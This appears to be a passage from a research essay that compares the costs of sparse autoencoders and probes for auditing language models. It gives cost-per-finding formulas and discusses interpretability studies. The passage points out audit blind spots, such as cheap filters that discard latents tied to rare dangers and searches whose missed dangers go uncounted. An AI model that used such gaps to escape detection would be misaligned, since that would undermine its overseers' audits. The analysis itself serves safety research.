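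An unrelated model needs a new dictionary, but the auditor can reuse the labelled prompts and train new probes for a few cents each. This favors probes if the auditor asks the same questions about two unrelated models. SAEs then have fixed costs of $10,200 and cost another $1,500 per question, because the auditor can reuse the small test sets but must look for latents in each model. Probes still cost about $2,000 per question, so the break-even point rises from 6 questions to 21.

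Covering all 42 layers with a dictionary each takes about 2.0 × 10²¹ operations, or about $17,600 at the same assumed price. That is 18 times as many operations as one dictionary takes, rather than 42 times, because one full pass through the model supplies the activations for every layer. A single dictionary that spans several layers can take even more operations, because its decoder connects every pair of layers. McDougall and colleagues explain that the operations then grow with the square of the number of layers, unless the software skips the inactive latents, which makes the growth roughly linear.

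Cheaper language models help both methods. They lower F by reducing the price of describing latents, but they also write and label examples for probes, which reduces the SAE's saving on each question. The second effect can be large. Between the generous and less generous cases, the labour for a probe falls from 20 hours to 6. If the SAE's labour stayed at 10 hours, that change alone would make the SAE more expensive than a probe on every question.

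### The cost of a finding in open-ended search

The break-even formula doesn't apply to open-ended search, because the auditor has no list of questions to count. A better measure is the average cost of each real problem found:

cost per finding = F / (m × p) + v / p

Here m is the number of candidates that someone examines, such as suspicious latents, v is the cost of examining one, and p is the share of candidates that are real problems. F now includes the cost of running the search.

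Suppose an auditor pays the generous estimate of $5,100 in fixed costs and examines 1,000 latents at $25 each, for 15 minutes of a researcher's time per latent. If one latent in 500 leads to a real problem, the auditor finds two, at about $15,000 each. A free dictionary would lower the cost per problem by only $2,550. If one latent in 100 led to a real problem, the cost per problem would fall to about $3,000. A better way of choosing candidates would therefore save more than cheaper training.

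Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also see finding the right latents as a central bottleneck. Their agent first picks latents that are more active on one group of prompts than on others, and a language model then keeps only 0.2 to 4 per cent of them. But the user has to name a subject, such as explosives, before the search begins, so the method doesn't find dangers nobody has thought of.

The most detailed measurement of such costs comes from biology. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) examined 141 latents from a model that predicts protein structure. For each latent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw four pieces of protein on which the latent was active and one on which it was supposed to be inactive, and had to pick the odd one out. The 17 latents on which Claude succeeded at least half the time counted as interpretable. The test cost $28.76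 in total, or $1.69 per interpretable latent.

They then tested only the latents that recurred in two other SAEs trained from different starting points. There were 17 of these, of which nine were interpretable, at $0.33 each. The saving leaves out the cost of training the two extra SAEs, which they did not record but thought would probably exceed the cost of testing all 141 latents. A simpler filter needed only one SAE and kept latents that were active mostly on a single type of amino acid. With it, they found 14 of the 17 interpretable latents in the full set after testing 25.

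The cheaper search, which filtered latents by recurrence, also missed most of the more interesting results, discarding four of the five latents that passed Claude's test and responded to functional sites in proteins, such as places that bind zinc. An auditor who used this filter to save money might similarly lose the latents for rare dangers. Claude's judgements were weak evidence of biological meaning, since a rule based only on amino acid types did slightly better on the same test. Interpretable latents are also much easier to find than dangers in a language model, so $0.33 and $1.69 do not indicate what a safety finding would cost.

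An auditor deciding whether to add an SAE to other tools needs to know the extra cost per extra finding. If language models reading transcripts would have found the same problems, the SAE adds no findings, however low its average cost per finding. Finding the flaw in Commit0 with Hodoscope, for example, cost less than $17 in human reading time at the rate assumed here, plus the cost of the language model's summaries. AuditBench measured how often an SAE helped an agent, but not what that help cost.

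Nobody has measured p for dangerous behaviour that arose naturally, with an SAE or any rival method. Nor has anyone measured how many such dangers a search misses, or how long people spend following up latents that turn out to be harmless. Developers could collect much of this data during their own audits by recording every lead, the tool that produced it, the hours spent on it and the result. Missed dangers would be harder to count, because developers would learn of them only through another method or an incident.
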